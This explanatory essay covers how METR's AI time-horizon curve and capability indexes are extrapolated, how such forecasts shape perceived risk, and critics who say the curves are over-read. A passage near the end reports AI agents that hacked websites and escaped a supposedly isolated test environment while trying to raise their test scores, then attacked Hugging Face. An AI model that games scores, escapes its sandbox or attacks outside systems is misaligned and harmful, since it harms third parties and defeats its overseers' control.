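# Extrapolating exponential AI progress and how it affects the perception of risk

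## Exponential growth, extrapolation and the perception of risk

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Several measures of artificial intelligence (AI) capability have grown roughly exponentially for some years, and people now routinely extrapolate them to argue about how dangerous AI will become, and how soon. The best-known curve comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, describes researchers and investors studying the curve for any sign of a slowdown or a speed-up. Its reporter, who visited METR's office, came away with "an uneasy sense" of what the curve might mean.

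### Four kinds of growth

In everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast. The mathematical meaning has nothing to do with speed: a quantity that doubles once a century grows exponentially, and one that gains a million units every year does not. The formula is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/d)

where N₀ is the starting value, t is time and d is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. The doubling time stays the same however large the quantity gets, so the amount added keeps rising. Linear growth, N(t) = N₀ + a·t, adds the same amount a in every period.

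A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Bacteria in a dish follow one: they double and double again until a nutrient runs short. The usual formula, for a ceiling K, is

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size, so doubling times shrink. The simplest formula, N(t) = N₀ / (1 − t/T), reaches infinity at the finite date T. With N₀ = 1 and T = 2, the first doubling takes one step, the second half a step and the third a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit in before step 2. No real quantity does this, so anyone who fits a hyperbola has to expect something to break the pattern before T. Hyperbolic growth comes up in discussions of AI because doubling times could shrink through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human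 work.

In the table, three of these curves start at 1. At each step the linear curve adds 1 and the exponential doubles, while the sigmoid grows towards a ceiling of 1,000. The last two columns give the heights of the exponential and the sigmoid on a logarithmic axis, measured in doublings from the starting value.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Sigmoid | Exponential, log height | Sigmoid, log height |
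|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 60 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 204 | 8 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | 10 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 804 | 12 | 9.7 |
| 14 | 15 | 16,384 | 943 | 14 | 9.9 |

At step 6 the exponential is at 64 and the sigmoid at about 60. Someone whose measurements are accurate to within 10% could not tell which curve they were on. By step 10 the values are 1,024 and about 506, and the sigmoid has just passed its inflection point, where growth starts slowing down.

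Assuming a sigmoid from the outset would not help much, because the early points carry almost no information about the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 10,000 moves the value at step 6 only from 60.2 to 63.6. In the questions and answers on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it does not fit a sigmoid to its own data partly because small differences in the early data produce wildly different ceilings. It adds that it has seen no slowing so far. That is a fair reason for drawing the simpler curve, but it is not evidence that there is no ceiling, since an exponential would fit the early part of a sigmoid just as well.

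### The same numbers on a logarithmic axis

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 512 to 1,024. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log N = log N₀ + (t/d) · log 2, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The sigmoid follows that line at first and then flattens, while a hyperbola curves upward.

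Where a chart ends affects where an exponential seems to take off. When the exponential is plotted on a linear scale up to step 10, the first six steps look nearly flat, since the value at step 6 is 64, a sixteenth of the full height, and then the line rises steeply. When the chart extends to step 20, the value at step 10 is only about a thousandth of the full height, and the steep rise appears further to the right. The last few steps look like a take-off wherever the chart ends, although the curve itself has no point where growth suddenly speeds up. A chart that ends at the present therefore always seems to show a take-off happening now.

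A logarithmic axis removes that illusion but creates another, because a straight line hides the fact that each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined. However, it shows changes in the growth rate much more clearly. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's explainer for policymakers, starts with a linear axis and switches to a logarithmic one to show METR's line getting steeper during 2024.

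### How METR builds its time horizon

The usual way to measure an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that benchmarks make poor long-run curves because models soon score near the top, someone writes a harder test, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the chart, avoids this problem by putting every task on one scale, the time a skilled human needs for it.

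The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. The researchers used estimates for 21 tasks that had no human times.

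Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. For every model the researchers then fitted a curve for the chance of success:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the length of task the model completes half the time. This is called the model's time horizon. The same curve gives a horizon for 80% success, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and, since the curve is symmetric, about 20% of five-hour tasks.

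A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes much faster. In a note on the measure's limits by one of the paper's main authors, METR (2026) also warns that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can hand over every task shorter than X, and that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. The human times come from people new to the project, who are more like a new contractor than someone who knows the code. Horizons also vary by domain. For tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

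The number is also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. METR puts the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction. In the table above, the exponential and the sigmoid do not differ by a factor of two until step 10.

The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.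 The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, a bias the reanalysis could not address.

Equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart. A constant doubling time in task length does not necessarily mean that AI capability is improving at a constant rate.

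By May 2026 METR was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite had too few hard tasks left. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That round adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

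### Capability indexes

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

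The formula behind the index has the same form as METR's, with the model's ability in place of the logarithm of the time horizon. An index that rises by the same number of points each year therefore describes the same sort of progress as a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate. Only the second gets called exponential, so much of what makes the word sound dramatic is the choice of unit.

### Extending the line

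Extrapolation means extending a fitted trend beyond the data behind it. OpenAI's model o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about 91 times as long, or six and a half doublings. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days, which would put the first model with a one-month horizon around the end of 2028. Their own central estimate was later, mid-2029, because o3 was above the fitted line. The date depends more on the doubling time than on any single model's horizon. If o3's true horizon were only half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, about seven months, but if the doubling time were half as long, the date would come forward by almost two years.

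Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval about two years wide. It does not account for the chance that the trend changes or that results on tidy test tasks do not carry over to real work. They regarded these two possibilities as the larger part of the uncertainty.

### Forecast, risk and feeling

People who discuss these curves often conflate a forecast, the probability of harm they infer from it, and the resulting feeling. A November 2026 blog post by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, covers all three in a few lines. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had just reported that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on a version of the Epoch index. Thezvi concluded from this that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, that such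 a fast arrival would probably kill everyone, and that the situation looks "rather grim".

Extrapolating a capability curve can forecast what AI will be able to do, but estimating the risk also requires the probability of harm if AI reaches that level, which no capability chart contains. Suppose two people both put a 60% chance on AI reaching some level of ability by 2030. One thinks that level would lead to catastrophe 1 time in 100, the other 1 time in 2. Multiplying the probabilities gives a risk by this route of 0.6% for the first person and 30% for the second. Their estimates of harm rest on arguments about whether people could control such systems, who would use them and for what. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out catastrophic harm from a system with a one-month horizon, but they did not estimate its probability.

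Two people who both put the risk at 5% may differ greatly in how much they fear it, since no rule converts a probability into an amount of fear. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, rejects the panic without disputing the chart. He grants for the sake of argument that METR drew its graph carefully, but objects that 50% success on software tasks is no reason to panic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the forecast itself, citing company data on real work that fall well short of the extrapolated lines.

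"Dread" also needs care, because it has two meanings. In ordinary use, it means fear of something approaching. In research on how people judge hazards, it is the name of a factor, a group of qualities that tend to go together in people's ratings. Hazards that rank high on this factor seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. Someone can rate a hazard high on the dread factor without feeling frightened while answering, and can dread an exam even though exams rank low on it.

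### Three views

Views on extrapolating exponential AI progress fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that most people underestimate exponential growth, picturing something closer to a straight line, and should be more alarmed than they are. The second holds that forecasters read too much into the curves, either because the tests overstate what AI can do or because this kind of growth runs into limits. The third, which is compatible with either of the others, holds that frightening people with forecasts is a bad way to get them to act, whether or not the forecasts are accurate. The first two camps disagree partly about psychology, including how badly people misjudge exponential growth and whether showing them the curve helps. They also disagree about whether AI capability is really growing exponentially, how long that could continue, and how earlier extrapolations of this kind turned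 out. The dispute with the third camp is about why a projected rise causes dread and whether people who hear such forecasts change their beliefs or behavior.

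## The view that people underrate the curve and should be more alarmed

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, put this view bluntly on a podcast recorded in February 2025. "I am an expert telling you you should freak out," she said in *The most important graph in AI right now*. The argument behind such statements usually runs like this:

1. AI capability grows by doubling.
2. People picture the future by extending the recent past in a straight line, so they expect too little.
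3. Early in a run of doublings not much seems to be happening, and that is also when action is cheapest.
4. People should therefore raise the alarm before the evidence is obvious to everyone.

The doubling alone doesn't show that people should be more alarmed. There must also be a reason to expect harm somewhere along the curve, and something useful that people could do beforehand. Psychologists have tested in experiments the claim that people intuitively underestimate exponential growth, but a physicist made it famous.

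### Bartlett's bottle

Albert Bartlett, a physics professor in Boulder, Colorado, first gave his lecture *Arithmetic, Population and Energy* in September 1969 and eventually gave it more than 1,700 times. In the transcript, he tries to convince his audience that the "greatest shortcoming of the human race" is its inability to understand the exponential function. Dividing 70 by a percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, so anything that grows 7% a year doubles in about ten years. Bartlett remarked that people ignore a news story about 7% annual growth but are alarmed by a headline saying that crime has doubled in a decade, although both describe the same trend.

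Bartlett's best-known example also appears in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, a paper he first published in 1978. Someone puts one bacterium in a bottle at 11:00, the bacteria double every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. At 11:55 it is still 97% empty, and Bartlett asks whether a bacterium would see a problem. Finding three more bottles quadruples the space but adds only two minutes. Bartlett used the example to answer someone who had written to a Boulder newspaper that population growth was no problem because the valley had 15 times as much open space as developed land. He pointed out that the bottle is one-sixteenth full at 11:56, four minutes before it runs out of space.

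The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether the growth will continue. American electricity use had doubled about every ten years for a long time. Bartlett told his audience that this growth had stopped, though not because anyone understood the arithmetic, and calculated that another decade of it would have used more electricity than all the earlier years combined. World oil production grew by about 7% a year for roughly a century, until the exporting countries in OPEC raised their prices. Bartlett thought a bell-shaped curve described the use of a finite resource better than an exponential did. People may well have misunderstood exponential growth in both cases, but anyone who extrapolated the trend would also have been wrong.

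Bartlett also warned of a different danger. His bacteria suffer when growth reaches its limit, whereas people who are alarmed about AI fear that growth will continue, and most of them would welcome a limit. His claim about perception does carry over, and El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) apply it to AI in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, citing Bartlett just after they describe a forecast in which AI and research speed each other up. Even so, they call the idea of such an explosion theoretical and not yet validated.

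### The lily pond

Many people know the same calculation as a riddle. Water lilies on a pond double in area every day and cover it completely on day 30, choking everything else in the water. On what day do they cover half? The answer is day 29. *And Still Easier*, in the New Zealand Listener (1939), presented the puzzle as a brain-teaser rather than a warning, with a lake that fills in 237 days. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of growth on a finite planet, used the riddle to show how suddenly growth can reach a limit. Carroll addressed it, in *Parables about Volunteers and Volunteering*, to people who thought they could put off volunteering until next year.

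With k days to go, the lilies cover 2^(−k) of the pond. They reach 1% when 2^k = 100, so k = log₂ 100, or about 6.6 days before the end. At least 99% of the water is clear for more than three-quarters of the month.

The pond also shows why acting early can take so little work. Pulling up half the lilies delays the pond being covered by one day, whenever the owner does it, but this means clearing about one two-millionth of the pond on day 10 and a quarter of it on day 29.

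An owner who doubts that the lilies are dangerous may still do best to clear them early. Suppose the cost of clearing them is proportional to their area, so that it is 1 unit now and 8 units in three days, when the owner will know for certain whether they are dangerous. If p is the probability that they are, waiting costs 8p on average, so acting now is cheaper whenever p is above 1/8. It can therefore be worth raising an alarm that is probably false. The case for acting early is stronger if nobody will be able to clear the pond after three days.

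False alarms do harm, though. In a LessWrong discussion, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, one participant warned others who expected very rapid progress that they would "look pretty crazy" if they were wrong. They might also have neglected their own careers and the institutions where influence takes years to build. If either harm is large, the loss from acting early is more than 1 unit, and the probability has to be higher to justify it.

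The riddle assumes that the owner knows the size of the pond, that the doubling time stays constant, and that covering the pond kills it. None of these assumptions is certain to hold for AI. Nobody knows at what level AI would become dangerous, but even a large error in estimating that level has a limited effect on the timing. If the dangerous time horizon turned out to be ten times longer than expected, AI would reach it 3.3 doublings later, or about 23 months at the doubling time Kwa and colleagues measured. A change in the doubling time can matter more. If the lilies slowed to one doubling every two days from day 20, they would cover the pond on day 40 instead of day 30, and if they kept slowing they might never cover it.

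The argument depends most on the assumption that growth leads to harm. A choked pond is clearly bad, but a longer time horizon in itself only means that AI can do more useful work.

### From the pond to February 2020

In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser published an essay called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". The earlier failure was over COVID-19. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* quotes his complaint that politicians, journalists and commentators kept treating the pandemic as remote or local long after the trend had made its scale obvious. He thought that people who called AI a bubble were repeating the mistake, and his evidence included METR's curve, which had then reached about two hours.

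Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, took the comparison to a far larger audience in *Something Big Is Happening* (2026). The essay drew more than 80 million views, according to its Wikipedia article. Shumer asked readers to remember February 2020, when people stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, and said that AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger.

Shumer also extended METR's curve from the nearly five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. He expected AI to work independently for days within a year, for weeks within two, and on month-long projects within three. His arithmetic is sound, since at one doubling every seven months, five hours becomes about 176 hours in three years, slightly more than a working month. But he treats METR's hours as the time an AI system can work alone, which they do not measure.

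Most of his other evidence comes from his own job. In the version that Fortune printed, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), he describes asking an AI for an app, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to finished work. He wrote that people in the industry were "not making predictions" and were only reporting what had already happened to them. His account is reasonable testimony about software, but his claim that law, medicine and accounting come next is a prediction.

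Even people who work with the curve can underestimate it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster at METR wrote that her January 2026 predictions about software engineering felt "much too conservative" a month later. People can make this kind of error without assuming linear growth if they use last year's doubling time after progress has sped up.

COVID may also make this view look stronger than it is, because the people who extended the line turned out to be right, whereas they would have been wrong with Bartlett's electricity figures. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends a fairer test, which is to write predictions down and compare them with what happens, because people who fail to imagine exponential growth may also avoid remembering that they failed.

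### What plays the part of contagion

Anyone who extended the COVID curve in early 2020 knew why cases were rising. Each infected person passed the virus to others, who passed it on. If every case leads to two more within five days, new cases double every five days until people cut their contacts or too few are left to infect. This mechanism explains both why the growth is exponential and how it can end.

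METR's curve has no such built-in mechanism. A model that can finish a two-hour task does not automatically produce one that can finish a four-hour task.

Shumer gives two reasons why the growth should continue. The first is that some of the richest institutions in history are committing trillions of dollars to AI, which could sustain progress for years, but only as long as investors keep paying. The second is that AI now helps to build AI. On his account, the companies concentrated on coding first because building better AI takes a great deal of code, so a model that codes well can help make its successor. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who estimated that AI was only one or two years away from building the next generation on its own.

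AI research done by AI most resembles contagion, because existing systems help to build the next ones. Shumer's main example is an early stage of this. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself", and explained that its team had used early versions to debug the training, manage the deployment and diagnose test results. People still ran the project and used the model as a tool. The charity 80,000 Hours is similarly guarded in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, which presents "AI starts to build itself… maybe" as a separate piece of evidence from METR's graph.

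Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, rejects the comparison for another reason. He argues that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, while AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. James Pethokoukis similarly notes in *AI anxiety* that fewer than one in five American business establishments use AI, and that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. These are good objections to Shumer's claim that most office workers are about to go through what programmers have. Shumer partly concedes them, since he expects the effects to take time to spread through the economy and thinks licensed and heavily regulated work will be affected later. The objections are much weaker against the idea that AI will speed up AI research, which requires only a few companies to use their own models.

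### The curve and the loop in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane describe it as extrapolating and simulating current trends, with AI and research beginning to reinforce each other around 2027.

If AI speeds up AI research, growth can become faster than exponential. At a steady seven months per doubling, ten doublings take 70 months. If each doubling speeds up research enough to make the next one 10% shorter, ten doublings take about 46 months, and any number of doublings takes less than 70. This is hyperbolic growth. But if each doubling is also about 10% harder to achieve than the last, the speedup nearly disappears. A straight line fitted to past data doesn't show how large either effect is.

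Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, used both kinds of argument in November 2026. He made his own naive extrapolation to recursive self-improvement and cited Benjamin Todd, who had extended Anthropic's figures for the share of its AI research that its model Claude leads. Todd's extrapolation shows Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with something close to full automation plausible by the end of that year. A share can't go above 100%, so this curve, like the pond, has a known ceiling.

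The causal part of the case comes from METR's November report, which attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI used in research, though with wide uncertainty. Mowshowitz says this puts actual progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and he sees no clear bottleneck. His argument needs the causal claim because scores on a capability index can't show by themselves that recursive self-improvement is happening. METR was more cautious and said it might be missing important bottlenecks.

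A steepening curve would not by itself prove that AI is speeding up AI research. Some forecasters expect time horizons to accelerate even without that feedback loop, because a ten-day task requires few skills that a one-day task does not. If AI systems gained skills at a constant rate, their time horizons would then grow faster and faster.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether progress is accelerating. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the acceleration shows up only when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once without a lasting change in its rate. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to take part of the case for early alarm on trust. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and suggests a subpoena.

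Mowshowitz and Shumer also give very different advice. Mowshowitz says that people could stop the AI companies, or that the companies could choose to stop. Shumer tells his readers to build up savings and spend an hour a day experimenting with AI, which may be sensible for a worried employee but does nothing to slow AI progress.

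## The view that the curve is being over-read

People who hold this view accept that test scores are rising fast, and need not dispute any of the data on METR's chart, but they deny that the alarming conclusion follows. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits that conclusion into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Many critics accept the direction but doubt both the speed and whether test results can establish it.

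### What "5,000 times more capable" means

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues mainly that AI will be more dangerous if it develops in an economy that pursues endless growth. To show how fast AI is developing, the paper extrapolates METR's trend, in which the 80% horizon doubles about every seven months. It calculates that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

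The length of the tasks doubles every seven months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. A 5,000-fold increase takes 12.3 doublings, or a little over seven years. This multiplication is right, but O'Neill and colleagues first call task length "task difficulty", then "AI capability", and conclude that AI systems become over three times more capable each year.

The forecast is easier to judge in hours. According to Second Thoughts, GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people five minutes. Tasks that a model completes 80% of the time are usually four to six times shorter, so GPT-4's 80% horizon was about a minute. A 5,000-fold increase would raise that to 83 hours, or about two working weeks, so the forecast is that by 2030 AI will complete four out of five software tasks that take a skilled person two weeks. That would matter a great deal, but few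 people would call a programmer who can finish a two-week project 5,000 times more capable than one who can only do one-minute jobs.

The multiple also depends on the unit. The table shows a model whose time horizon starts at one hour and doubles four times. The third column applies METR's formula to a single one-hour task, assuming that the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon. The last column assumes that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five points on the Epoch index, a rule of thumb that Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, attributes to Epoch AI.

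| Doublings | 50% time horizon | Success on a one-hour task | Gain on the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 hours | 64% | 5 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 77% | 10 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 86% | 15 |
| 4 | 16 hours | 92% | 20 |

Someone could describe the same progress as a sixteenfold improvement, a sixfold drop in failures or a gain of 20 points. The gain in points can't be expressed as a multiple because the index has no natural zero.

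O'Neill and colleagues follow their projection with the caveat that it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Even if it applied perfectly, 5,000 would still be a ratio of task lengths.

Dropping the number doesn't make the progress smaller, though. Danger depends on which tasks a system can complete, and one that could carry out a two-week cyberattack would be dangerous whatever multiple of GPT-4 it represented. Other units can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Success on the one-hour task rises by 14 points with the first doubling of the model's horizon and by only 6 with the fourth, even though the horizon is growing as steadily as before.

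### Half the time and four times in five

Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Claude Opus 4.5's falls from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, METR's figures were at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

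METR's formula shows where the gap comes from. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and solving for the two horizons gives

h₅₀ / h₈₀ = 4^(1/β)

when the formula uses natural logarithms. The ratio depends only on β, the steepness of the curve. A ratio of four to six corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1, while the Opus 4.5 figures, with a ratio of almost 11, give about 0.6.

A wide gap therefore means that success falls off slowly with task length, so the model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. Second Thoughts quotes Natalia Coelho's observation that leading models struggled with some tasks that take people under ten minutes while excelling at others that take hours or days. People who work on AI call this pattern jagged, a term that Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. If Opus 4.5's curve held at the extremes,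 the model's horizon for 99% success would be about seven seconds. The fit is unreliable that far out, since a few faulty tasks could distort it, but it shows that a five-hour horizon is little guarantee of reliability.

How much reliability matters depends on the job. An AI system that must get 20 steps right, with an 80% chance at each, will succeed about 1% of the time. If it can recognise a failed step and retry it once, the chance at each step rises to 96%, assuming the attempts are independent. This is often possible in software, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but a mistaken research conclusion may go unnoticed. An attacker can tolerate far more failure. Four independent attempts with a 50% chance each give a 94% chance of at least one success, though the real figure would be lower because a model that fails once is likely to fail again in the same way. A company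 deciding what work to hand over should consider the 80% horizon or a stricter one, but a security team should also consider the 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon has also been rising. O'Neill and colleagues got their seven-month doubling time from 80% horizons. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models, which could have suggested that reliability had stalled. Mythos Preview's was almost seven times as long, though the comparison is rough because METR had revised its task suite in between. Requiring 80% success makes the forecast dates later but doesn't flatten the curve. A fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months at seven months per doubling.

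### From tests to real work

A bigger doubt is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work at any success rate. Second Thoughts reports that in the largest group of METR's original tasks, the instructions were unambiguous and needed little background, a program scored the answers, and the AI never had to deal with other people. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while they put writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. The results were fairly consistent across the messiness levels tested, but those levels leave out most of the range that matters.

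Progress could also be slower on messy work than on tidy software tasks. Second Thoughts compares this with manufacturing, where costs fall as production grows, but much faster for transistors than for wind turbines. A seven-month doubling time for tidy software tasks would then be weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at management or negotiation.

Ramez Naam uses data on real work from a report that OpenAI published in September 2026. OpenAI grouped its internal research tasks by how long they would take a person and recorded how often its models finished them with and without human help. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, with no clear improvement by July.

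He compares this with about three hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Applying the five-point rule to OpenAI's own models, he would expect about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the figure from real work. *AI 2027* had forecast 11 hours by July 2026, 44 times the real-work figure. He thinks Anthropic's data support the same conclusion. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, but the company reports none that Claude completes autonomously.

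The commentator Richard Hanania, who considers AI a normal technology, used Naam's article in an argument about whose evidence to trust. He writes that people who share his view look at market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or destruction listen to people in the industry. A critic had objected that METR's horizons, the Epoch index and the RE-Bench machine-learning research tasks all show rapid exponential growth, and that this implies very short timelines. Hanania answered with Naam's chart. The chart is a fair reply to someone who extrapolates from benchmarks alone, but it does not show that the markets are right. Naam himself expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. He also remarks that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

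Naam warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable, which explains part of the gap between them. In his November follow-up, he adjusts the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes, to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools, and adds a figure of nine minutes from Google. He calculates that horizons projected from the Epoch index are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. But METR times people who are new to a project, and he notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from 33 to about three. The flat results in the first half of the year could also mean that researchers handed over harder work as the models improved.

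A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or just under three years at METR's original rate, and Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. He therefore stresses that the gap is growing. Between June and October, he says, the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicted. If that continues, the horizon on real work has a longer doubling time, and the forecast dates could slip by many years. But a few months of data from one company are not enough to establish a doubling time.

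Events in 2026 also showed that AI capability carries over from tests to real systems in at least one area, hacking. *Is This the Singularity?* describes agents that hacked an Australian government website, tried to break into other government and university sites, and stole data from private companies. In the best-known case, hundreds of agents trying to improve their test scores escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, breaking through real defences.

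These incidents are consistent with Naam's view, since he expects superhuman AI in the kinds of work where a machine can check the result, and someone who breaks into a computer knows at once whether it worked. But they suggest that the gap between tests and reality is smaller for hacking than for research, so his 15-minute figure is a poor guide to what AI could do in an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) blames the developers, who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it is not very reassuring, since developers could be just as careless with a more capable system.

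### How fast the economy can absorb it

James Pethokoukis argues in *AI anxiety* that the economy would change gradually even if the tests were accurate. Adoption is slow because companies have to redesign their processes and retrain staff before a new technology pays off, and the early spending can lower measured output. People may also use higher productivity to work less, which would improve their lives but hold back growth.

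His other two reasons concern the parts of the economy that AI doesn't speed up. The first is that when some services become very cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on things that still take human time, such as health care and education. Those slower sectors then count for more in overall growth, which economists call the Baumol effect. The second is that a process with several necessary stages can go no faster than its slowest stage allows. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and AI eliminates two years of computer work, the drug still takes eight years, so the whole project is only 1.25 times as fast.

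Pethokoukis concludes that some urgency may be justified but that alarming comparisons with early 2020 probably aren't. He thinks Shumer's advice to start using the best AI tools is prudent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed similar points into a general position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that it doesn't mean predictable either.

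Narayanan applied this to capability charts in a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. He said that many technology leaders see the numbers going up and predict that human labour will become unnecessary or that humanity is in danger. He considers these valid worries and is glad that people research them. But he thinks effects on that scale, good or bad, will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between them and rising capability. Mounk replied that a change as large as electricity still seems rather abnormal. Narayanan's claim is mainly about how fast the change will happen and how much say people will have in it.

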